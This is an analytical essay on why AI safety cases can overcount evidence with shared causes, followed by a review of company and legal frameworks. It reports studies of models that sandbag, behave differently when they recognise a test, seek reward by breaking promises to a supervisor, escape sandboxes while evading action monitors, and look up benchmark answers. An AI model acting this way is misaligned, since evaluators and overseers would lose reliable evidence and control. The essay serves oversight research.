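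Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour, though. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as what an agent does when it meets a warning or a restriction partway through a long task. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. The correct objective and a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions. This may fit with peralice's result, since the added line named what the benchmark measured.

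Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes a similar finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers. Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. The size and direction of the error depend on what the model thought the test was for, so a developer can't correct for awareness of being tested by marking every result down a little.

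Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, creates the same problem in capability tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 at different stages of its training. In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment. As training went on, it reasoned increasingly about being in an evaluation. This reasoning did not increase in a variant where a low score would block deployment. The released o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of samples of the original test, up from 1.7% at the end of its capability training. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, cite newer results in which models understated their abilities on tests that seemed to be about safety and did better on tests that seemed to be about capability.

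This undermines the natural strategy of arguing in a safety case that a model is aligned and that, even if it weren't, it would be too weak to do serious harm. A misaligned model that recognised the tests and wanted its developer to deploy it would behave well in the alignment tests and do badly in the capability tests. Both arguments could then be wrong at once, even though they appear to rest on different evidence. The problem affects claims that a model lacks a capability much more than claims that it has one, because deliberate underperformance can't produce a high score.

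### Models that please the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what the developer wanted, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two kinds of model behave identically, so a passed test is equally likely from either and has a likelihood ratio of 1.

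To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that cares only about what its developers want should do what the leadership prefers each time, while a reward-seeker should do what the grader rewards.

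| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in capability training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in capability training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also tried harmless preferences, such as whether code should use double quotes, across 14 coding tests. Versions from later in training generally sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that later versions simply absorb any new document more readily. The researchers separately tested a model that others had trained to cheat for reward. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

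None of these versions of o3 had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. But they show that a model can keep its promises for a reason that disappears when the grading changes. It is also unclear how well safety training removes this tendency, since a model can pass that training by working out what its new graders reward.

Højmark and colleagues use "grader" broadly, to include a monitor that watches the model after release, so reward-seeking can affect much of a safety case at once. A reward-seeker may do well in alignment tests because a grader scores them, earn good ratings because users are in effect grading it, and behave well in a closely monitored trial because it expects someone to check. A reviewer could easily count these as three separate signs of alignment, but none of them shows what the model would do if it believed nobody was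 checking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are particularly worried about this in settings where privacy rules limit logging.

Reward-seeking distorts capability scores in a different way. A reward-seeking model usually aims for a high score and may cheat to get one. Cheating makes the model look more capable than it is, which is a problem if the safety case depends on its competence.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

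A large test can produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers have other AI models grade them. This works well if the grader detects the tested model's mistakes, but if both models have the same misconception, the grader will mark the resulting mistake as correct.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree because both are usually right, so the paper's measure compares their actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance given each model's accuracy. It also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer. The researchers then had language models judge other models' answers. One judge, Gemma 2 27B, assessed 38 models on about 8,700 questions each. Judges tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after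 controlling for those models' actual accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the models agreed in 60% of such cases. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and also between models that were more accurate. Choosing a grader from another company should therefore help, but the best graders from different companies may still make many of the same mistakes.

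The 60% concerns which wrong answer the models choose, whereas a safety case depends on how often two monitors miss the same misconduct, so the figure shouldn't go straight into a calculation about monitors. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, so agreement may partly reflect questions with tempting wrong answers. That doesn't help a safety case much, because a second grader adds little if a transcript is misleading enough to fool any grader.

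The models in both papers are old. The closest evidence for newer models comes from code. Ron and colleagues, and Nogueira and colleagues, found in 2026 that programs written by different AI models still failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Neither experiment tested graders of alignment, so the size of the effect among those graders is uncertain. I expect shared errors to matter most for honest mistakes, where the model and grader believe the same false thing. When a model knowingly lies, a grader with the same knowledge may be able to notice.

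### Written reasoning that leaves things out

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Testers read it to find out why a model behaved as it did, whether it suspected a test, and whether it failed on purpose, so one source supports several kinds of evidence. Monitorability is roughly how well a monitor can identify what a model is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls it a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases and notes that it has so far relied partly on written reasoning.

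That source is getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked in its tests before release, are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can solve harder problems without written working has less need to write down anything a monitor could catch.

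Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little such control. OpenAI's November study found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over what models write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

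In the reward-seeking study's tests for this tendency, two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In some transcripts, then, the model acted on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them, so readers could miss them.

Developers can monitor actions instead, but this has become less reliable too. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a developer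 who keeps action monitoring as a backup for reading the model's reasoning should expect both to weaken as models improve.

### Shared data, software and people

Tests can also share more ordinary causes of error. If test questions or answers are on the internet, a model may have seen them in training or look them up. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Claude Opus 4.6 trying to find a web-research benchmark's answers online and decrypt its data instead of solving the problems. A fault in shared software can affect several tests, as the cut-off did for Heron. If nobody has found the prompt that brings out an ability, capability tests will understate that ability, and so will a penetration test in which the same model plays the attacker.

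People also carry assumptions from one test to the next. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that o3 reasoned more about oversight as its training went on, also helped write the reward-seeking study, and both studies used versions of o3 from its capability training. The results do support each other because the methods differ, with one study counting what the model wrote and the other changing what it believes. But they are weaker evidence about AI models in general than two studies by separate teams on separate models would be.

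Outside evaluators can reduce this problem, depending on which tests they use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with six people, covering training, evaluations and internal use. These teams may well notice assumptions that OpenAI's staff have stopped questioning. But if they use OpenAI's scenarios and graders, they will inherit any faults in them, and Apollo Research has already developed some of its methods jointly with OpenAI. Apollo Research has kept the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge how independent its findings are.

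### Which evidence can fail together?

The table shows how each cause can affect the four kinds of evidence that a safety case might reuse.

| Shared cause | Alignment | Capability | Security | Product quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recognises tests | Conduct in tests may be better or worse than in use | Low scores may be deliberate | Affects tests where the model plays the attacker | Affects tests before release more than live use |
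| Model seeks reward | Good conduct may depend on a grader | Cheating may raise scores | Good conduct in logs may depend on monitoring | Good ratings may reflect flattery |
| AI graders share errors | Several graders may miss the same misconduct | Little effect if a program can check the answer | Affects AI review of logs | Several graders may approve the same false answer |
| Written reasoning is incomplete | Testers may misread the model's motives | Testers may miss sandbagging | Affects monitors that read reasoning | Little effect on ratings and complaints |
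| Tests share data, software or staff | Scenarios may all omit the same situation | Weak prompting or leaked answers may distort scores | Attack tests may share a faulty tool | The same conversations may serve as target and check |

Every cause applies in the alignment column. The main approaches in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) are running static tests, monitoring the model in use and hiring auditors to attack it. A developer could use all three and still rely on AI graders reading the model's reasoning for each one. Reports from an alignment team and a product team can look even more separate because they have different authors, users and tasks. But if the model has learned to please graders, both teams may record good results for that one reason.

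Other pairs of evidence are more independent. None of the first four causes affects a check that a sandbox has no route to the internet, so it pairs well with almost any behavioural test. Capability tests with answers that a program can verify don't share an AI grader's mistakes, so they are fairly independent of AI-graded conduct tests in that respect, though sandbagging can still link their errors. Incident reports based on real effects, such as a deleted file, are fairly independent of tests before release, because the file is gone whatever the model believed or wrote. But these reports reveal only harm that has already happened and that someone noticed.

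### Can developers test for the shared cause?

A developer could reply that a shared cause is a problem only until someone checks for it. If evaluation awareness might make the tests unreliable, the developer can measure it. This is a good reply, and a short calculation shows how much measuring helps.

Let f be the chance that a shared flaw is present and would let an unsafe model pass every test, and let d be the chance that a check would detect the flaw. If the check never gives a false alarm and finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is present falls to

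f(1 − d) / (f(1 − d) + 1 − f)

In the earlier example, f was 20%, and repeated testing could not raise confidence above 83.3%. The next table shows how a clean check changes that limit. In the last row, the flaw disables the check half the time, as would happen if half of the models that recognised tests did not mention this in their output.

| Check for the flaw | Chance of the flaw after a clean result | Limit on confidence |
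|---|---|---|
| No check | 20% | 83.3% |
| Detects the flaw 80% of the time | 4.8% | 95.5% |
| Same check, disabled by half of such flaws | 13.0% | 88.5% |

A good check therefore restores most of the lost confidence, but one that shares the tests' weakness restores much less. Real checks for evaluation awareness fall in between. The easiest method is to count how often models mention tests in their reasoning, but this misses awareness that they don't write down. In one test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight and reward fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become better motivated or had stopped writing such reasoning down.

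Reading the model's internal activity avoids that difficulty, but Anthropic's version uses an AI judge, which may have its own blind spots. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is probably the most direct approach, because it measures the gap in behaviour whatever caused it. But it can't cover dangerous situations that have never arisen in real use.

The check for reward-seeking has a similar weakness. Højmark and colleagues taught models about the grader through training documents, partly because a model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They show examples of this. One model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that, so it passed the test even though it was seeking reward.

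*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. The method does not test whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, which matters most if the model has something to hide. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring written reasoning to work, with an indicator for each. A single failure can show up on several indicators, so three warnings may have one cause. For the same reason, a reviewer shouldn't count five clean indicators as five independent pieces of evidence that monitoring works.

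Planting known faults is a more demanding check. AISI tested an AI monitor for cheating on examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases it missed, and still treated its results as a lower bound. The number of planted faults needs to be fairly large, because if a monitor finds all 20, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 14% of faults of that kind. People can also check AI graders by rereading transcripts that the graders passed. If they reread 300 chosen at random and find no misconduct, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the passed transcripts contain misconduct that a person would recognise.

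Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher, wrote in a personal note that testers can usually find hidden goals that developers have deliberately given a model, if the model is aware of them, but that today's conditions may be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming. Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, has already proved harder to detect. In AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), one team trained a set of models, some of them to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on correct examples restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

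That may not matter much for an inability argument. The developer needs to know what the model can do after such training, and doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging before. Alignment tests have no equivalent remedy, because training a model to behave well in a test changes the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

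## What do published safety frameworks and risk reports do with shared evidence?

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind a company's safety claims, but companies publish many of the rules they use to collect and weigh it. METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and its later comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve of them. The research centre GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these voluntary documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

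The published rules give a fair amount of guidance on using one safeguard for several risks and on carrying results from one model to the next. They give much less on what to do when one fault undermines several results, although OpenAI and Anthropic both clearly warn that this could happen. A company may deal with this internally, so a gap in its public documents doesn't show that it ignores the problem.

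### One safeguard for several risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability. A model reaches the High level in one of them when it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level when it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI had not specified safeguards for the Critical level when it published the framework, and it committed to halting development of any model that reached that level until it had. The requirements at the High level overlap.

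| Capability at the High level | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required before external release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external release | Required for large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

A model needs a separate report on misalignment safeguards if it is High in any of the three and can carry out long sequences of actions without human direction.

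The same security controls serve all three rows. This is ordinary reuse, not double counting, because each row concerns a different harm, but it changes how the risks combine. Suppose there is a 2% chance that thieves get past the controls and steal a model that is High in all three areas. If each risk had its own independent protection with the same 2% chance of failure, at least one protection would fail 5.9% of the time, and all three would fail together about eight times in a million. With shared controls, a failure is less likely, but the developer then faces all three risks at once. A developer that assessed each risk in a separate report could easily miss this, since 2% would look acceptable in each one.

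OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". This would be a common-mode failure. A jump in hacking ability is therefore a reason to recheck the evidence about biological weapons, even if the model has learned no new biology.

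The framework also has a second list, of abilities that need more research or could weaken the safeguards against other risks. It includes sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. If this happens, OpenAI plans either to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. Either response is sensible for one test, but the model may have underperformed on others for the same reason. If Heron's developer caught it hiding some of its hacking ability, the developer would also need to recheck its low score on the biology test.

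### Anthropic's thresholds, item by item

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out four thresholds and describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each one. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy lists Anthropic's own plans separately.

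The first threshold concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the second concerns novel ones. The third concerns misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. A model reaches the fourth when it can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as AI. Anthropic often recommends the same measures for different thresholds.

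| Measure or evidence | Known weapons | Novel weapons | Misaligned AI | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on misuse that are hard to get around | Yes | Stricter | | Stricter |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Stricter | | Stricter |
| Internal restrictions and code review | | | Yes | Stricter |
| Monitoring of models inside the company | | | Yes | Stricter |
| Evidence that models lack harmful propensities | | | Yes | Stricter |
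| Tests showing that models can't carry out irreversible sabotage | | | Yes | |

Five of the six items appear under more than one threshold. Anthropic acknowledges this, describing the later requirements as similar measures held to a higher standard. The safeguards have to stop individuals and fairly small teams at the first threshold, and well-resourced groups at the second. A report showing that hobbyists failed to defeat them would therefore support the first argument but add little support for the second. The FAA has the same rule for aircraft software, where an approval strict enough for one use can be too weak for a more critical one.

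The capability test is the only item that doesn't recur. Anthropic accepts that when a developer first has to argue that its models won't commit sabotage, the case may be "relatively simple" and rely heavily on what the models can't do. By the fourth threshold, models could be doing most of a company's research, so it would be hard to argue that they lacked the skill to sabotage it. The developer then has to depend on the three items above the capability test in the table, and should have started collecting that evidence long before.

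An older version of Anthropic's policy required a case about misalignment only once a model crossed a certain threshold for AI research. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's public change history that it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below that threshold, but was finding such judgements increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

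The four items in the misalignment column all support one claim, that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A shared fault is more serious here than for the weapons thresholds, because the items partly back each other up. Suppose each item has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000. But if there is a 2% chance that a single cause defeats all four, the chance that they all fail is at least 2%, which is 200 times as high.

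The AI itself could be such a cause. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them. If the same family of models writes the code, reviews it and reads the logs, a misaligned model could interfere with several pieces of evidence at once. In its definition of the third threshold, Anthropic says that models used inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained, as well as the evidence about their safety. At the fourth threshold, it calls for "very high evidentiary standards" and careful analysis of whether AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence.

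That is the strongest treatment of shared evidence in any of the company frameworks discussed here. It would make more sense to start it at the third threshold, where, by Anthropic's own description, the opportunity for tampering first arises. A developer that waits until the fourth may no longer be able to trust the records it needs for the analysis.

Since February 2026, the policy has also required Risk Reports, which cover all the company's deployed models together. In the first one, Anthropic assesses several kinds of catastrophic risk in a single document of more than a hundred pages, with an appendix on how it protects model weights and another listing every Claude model. Using a single document makes it easier to notice when the arguments about two risks rely on the same safeguard, but it also makes it easier to cite one finding many times. Which effect is stronger depends on whether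 the report gives the source of each finding.

### Weighing everything together

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its assessments draw on tests of the model, outside research, expert advice, monitoring after release and "insights from other deployed models". To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the test methods were.

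OpenAI's framework has no rule for discounting evidence that comes from a common source, and no step for checking whether it does. Two assessors could both follow the framework faithfully, yet one could treat a set of results as five reasons for confidence and the other could treat them as one. OpenAI may still reasonably prefer judgement to a formula, given the problems Graydon and Holloway found with formulas for calculating confidence.

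OpenAI has two rules that protect against shared faults even if nobody finds them. It treats what a model achieves in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better prompting or software may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. If a fault like Heron's thirty-second cut-off made every score too low, both rules would push the conclusion in the right direction. But they help only with evidence about capability, so they don't protect against a fault that makes a model look better behaved than it is.

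In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, most of which it describes as exploratory, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods and can evade monitoring of its written reasoning. But a developer would normally use those same methods to show that a model is below Tier 2. Suppose a model below Tier 2 always gets a clean result, and nine out of ten Tier 2 models would hide their ability well enough to get one too. A clean result then raises confidence that the model is below Tier 2 from 50% to only about 53%. Running several methods doesn't help much, because a Tier 2 model can by definition beat a variety of them. OpenAI's rule for cases where it can't rule out a tier therefore matters more here than any test result.

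OpenAI's two frameworks also share evidence. The newer one's tiers for biological weapons and hacking use much the same wording as the High and Critical levels in the older Preparedness Framework, so one set of tests can serve both. But the frameworks define severe harm very differently. In the Preparedness Framework it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the newer framework it includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A test that can rule out the larger harm may not rule out the smaller one, so an assessor who moves a conclusion from one document to the other has to check whether the test still supports it.

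### Dissent, vetoes and pauses

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training focus more on people who might notice a mistake than on rules for combining evidence. OpenAI admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseeable complexity.

As 卜 reported, the colleague who writes the dissenting report looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is sound.

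A dissenter who asks where each result came from is well placed to find double counting. The vetoes may add less protection than their number suggests. If three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a flaw and work independently, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. But if all three read the same document, and it leaves out the connection between two tests, they are more likely to all miss the problem. The reviewers' roles also overlap with those of the people they are checking. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese news report, the senior managers in charge of a training run, such as the head of research, are answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it also means that one reviewer may be judging work they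 are responsible for.

The guidelines are strongest on what happens after someone finds a problem. They ask the company to have a plan ready for pausing every affected training run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate a safety case. To do that quickly, staff need to know in advance which runs depend on which safeguards, and that is most of the information a reviewer needs to find shared evidence. They also ask the company to keep tamper-proof records of the model's interactions so that investigators can go back to the original data.

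In August, OpenAI described monitoring, alignment and security as three "reinforcing safeguards" and said it expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It sees this as the way to make all three safeguards keep up with more capable models. Relying on AI models would also give the three safeguards a common dependency, similar to the one in Anthropic's plans for its logs.

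The monitoring system that OpenAI described at the same time shows how layers can look more protective than they are. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine its actions and reasoning in more depth. The investigators can't catch anything the detectors miss, because they receive only what the detectors pass on. This is true even though the two stages examine different things and are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. If the detectors catch 90% of misconduct and the investigators confirm 95% of the misconduct they receive, the system catches 85.5%, which is less than either stage's own rate. The second stage reduces false alarms, but an assessor who counted it as a backup for the first would overestimate how much misconduct the system catches.

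In November, OpenAI arranged its safeguards by stage, from sandboxes in research to protection against misuse at release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that in the research stage the system stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This stop doesn't depend on anyone's view of the model's aims, so it complements the alignment evidence well. Reuse becomes risky at the reviews between stages, where it will be tempting to cite a clean sandbox record in favour of a model that is about to leave the sandbox.

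### From one model to the next

Companies release models too often to repeat every test each time. Their frameworks include several ways to keep using an earlier result, and each depends on a different assumption.

Google DeepMind relies on the margin between its alert threshold and the critical level to cover models developed before the next round of tests. Let m be that margin, e the possible error in the measurement and g the rate at which capability grows. The margin lasts for a time of

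(m − e) / g

If the gap is 20 points, the error is 5 and scores rise by 2 points a month, the margin lasts seven and a half months, which is enough for a developer that tests every six months. If progress speeds up to 5 points a month, the margin lasts only three months, and models could pass the critical level three months before the next test. The developer has to use the growth of earlier models to estimate the growth rate g for models it hasn't built.

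Anthropic's experience suggests that safety buffers are difficult to establish. Its first policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. It said that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of this kind, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. In the same review, it found that some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, which would have made any margin look larger than it was. Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This may well have improved each test, but a longer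 interval requires a larger margin.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework handles frequent releases with quick tests that staff can run on every model and occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests still work. The developer therefore reuses its earlier judgement of the test but collects a new score for each model. Suppose Heron's developer checks a quick test against a thorough one on Heron, then uses only the quick test on the next five models. If there is a 10% chance that the quick test no longer tracks real ability in newer models, all five results share that doubt. A reviewer might take five good results in a row as proof that the quick test is reliable, even though nobody has checked it since Heron.

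The framework also limits how much a company can infer from a good record. OpenAI treats past releases as an important source of information about existing risks, but notes that entirely new risks may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. When a model has a new ability, the record of earlier releases doesn't cover the risks that ability creates.

In a footnote to its recommendations, Anthropic suggests that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. This could be better than a series of hurried reports that copy from each other, because the developer would make the argument once and state its limits. The developer would need to define the category precisely enough for a reviewer to check whether a model belongs to it, for example as "models no more capable than Heron on these six tests" rather than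 "models similar to Heron".

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI keeps a report in force until there is a reason to change it. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which the report's justification would no longer hold, the kind of limit that outside reviewers wanted in the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting a model's risks, it reassesses them and updates the report as appropriate. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses that increase the risk, and serious incidents. Discovering that an old test was faulty isn't among them, but it fits the wording. If Heron's developer followed this rule, it should reopen its report after finding the thirty-second cut-off, even though Heron itself had not changed.

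OpenAI also reviews every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under EU rules. The second exception is practical because a new report will soon follow, but the new model's assessment may draw on insights from the older model's. For up to a month, those insights could rest on a report that was due for revision.

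A less visible connection between generations arises when one model helps build or test the next. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including data it generated and work it graded, so that they can remove the effects, according to IT之家. Suppose Heron graded the alignment tests for Heron 2. If someone later finds that Heron was misaligned, Heron 2's good test results are also in doubt, even though its report never cites a result about Heron. The FAA's rule that suppliers keep a list of everyone who uses a component serves the same purpose. Such a list may be harder to keep for an AI model, because its data can pass through several other models before reaching the one under review.

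### The EU and California rules

The phrase "similarly safe or safer" comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. As published in July 2025, the Code lets a developer rely partly on its assessment of an earlier model, called the safe reference model. That model must either have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know enough about the model's design and behaviour, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

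The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. And it must have no known difference in design, capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

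This is the most developed rule for reusing evidence in any of these documents, and it covers much of what aviation regulators ask for. It applies to one risk at a time, so a developer can reuse an earlier model's assessment for biological weapons and still need a new one for hacking. The rule also stops small increases from adding up, because it compares the new model with one that had a full assessment. If each model only had to be within 2% of the one before, the tenth in the series could score almost 20% higher than the first without anyone having fully assessed it.

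The condition on benchmarks is less convincing for misalignment. It treats a lower score as a sign of safety, which is reasonable for a model that tries its best. But a model that recognised the tests and wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to score slightly below its predecessor, and would then inherit a favourable assessment. Benchmarks of ability can also miss a change in propensities. On a test of persuasion alone, Gemini 3 Pro might have counted as similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite its greater use of manipulative techniques. The third condition should catch such a difference if the developer knows about it, but a developer that relied on the older assessment might not have run the test that would reveal it.

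Reusing evidence can also reduce outside scrutiny. Under the Code, developers normally have independent evaluators test a model, but they don't have to if it is similarly safe or safer than one already assessed. If the original assessment contained a hidden fault, the new model's assessment will contain it too, and skipping the independent tests removes one of the better chances of finding it.

California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026 according to TensorFeed, is mainly about disclosure. Large frontier developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, they also have to publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. The law has no equivalent of the EU's reference model and leaves developers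 to decide how far a new report may rely on an old one and how to treat evidence that supports several conclusions.

The law limits reuse by calling for a new report after a "substantial modification", so a developer has to decide when an updated model is different enough to need one. Training Heron for another week on office work might not seem substantial to a product team, but it could make the tests of what Heron does in a customer's network out of date.

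### Who checks from outside

According to METR, three companies said in their early frameworks that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts to help assess risks, test safeguards or advise on a release. In August, OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations as its new approach developed. Transluce and Apollo Research have since announced projects inside the company.

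Anthropic has a firmer arrangement, under which it plans to submit Risk Reports for its most capable models to at least one outside reviewer with relevant expertise and no stake in the result. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has been able to request such reviews, and it also has to approve the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic). Without such approval, a company could pick a reviewer who is unlikely to ask awkward questions, and readers of the review would have no way of knowing.

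How much an outside reviewer can find depends on how precise the company's claims are. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that current claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She adds that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks reflect more than training to do well on them. She therefore wants outside groups to spend less effort checking existing claims and more on producing new evidence, published in enough detail for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

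Her proposal would help with double counting in two ways. Outsiders may produce new evidence without relying on the company's tools and assumptions, though they often will rely on them if they work with the company's data. Published detail also lets readers see when two findings come from one test. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, to which Cotra contributed, gives an idea of what is practical. METR published an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. A reader could probably tell from the appendix which records the investigators used, but would find it harder to spot a faulty prompt that had affected several findings.

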